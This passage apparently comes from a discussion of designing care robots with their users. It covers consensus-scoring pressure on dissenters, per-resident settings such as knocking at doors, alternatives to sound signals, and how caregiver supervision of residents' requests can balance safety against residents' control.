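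Group methods can hide such a conflict. EETAS gives a team two points for agreeing on what the robot should do, and three more for finding conditions under which the team would accept something else. This scoring encourages people to look for compromises, but it also gives them a reason to pressure the last dissenter to give in. The organisers should therefore record objections separately and ask each person privately whether anything in the agreed behaviour could hurt them.

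Many conflicts can be avoided by giving each person their own setting. In the senior living facility, one resident wanted the robot to knock and wait for an answer, while another was happy for it to announce itself and come in. The robot can do both if it applies the right setting at each door. Shared rooms are harder, because a robot quiet enough for one person can be inaudible to another. The maker could replace the sound with a light and a vibrating wristband, and test these with people who have poor sight as well as poor hearing.

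Not every minority wish deserves this protection. If one participant dislikes the robot's colour, the majority can overrule him without harming him. If he says that the arm hurts, the maker should investigate even if the other 11 felt nothing, and should not raise the force limit until it knows why. The three caregivers Stegner and colleagues interviewed agreed that residents should be able to give the robot orders, but all wanted some supervision, for example in case a resident asked for food that reacts badly with her medicine. Caregivers can protect residents by blocking dangerous requests like this one, but if they can block any request, they control the robot and the resident does not.
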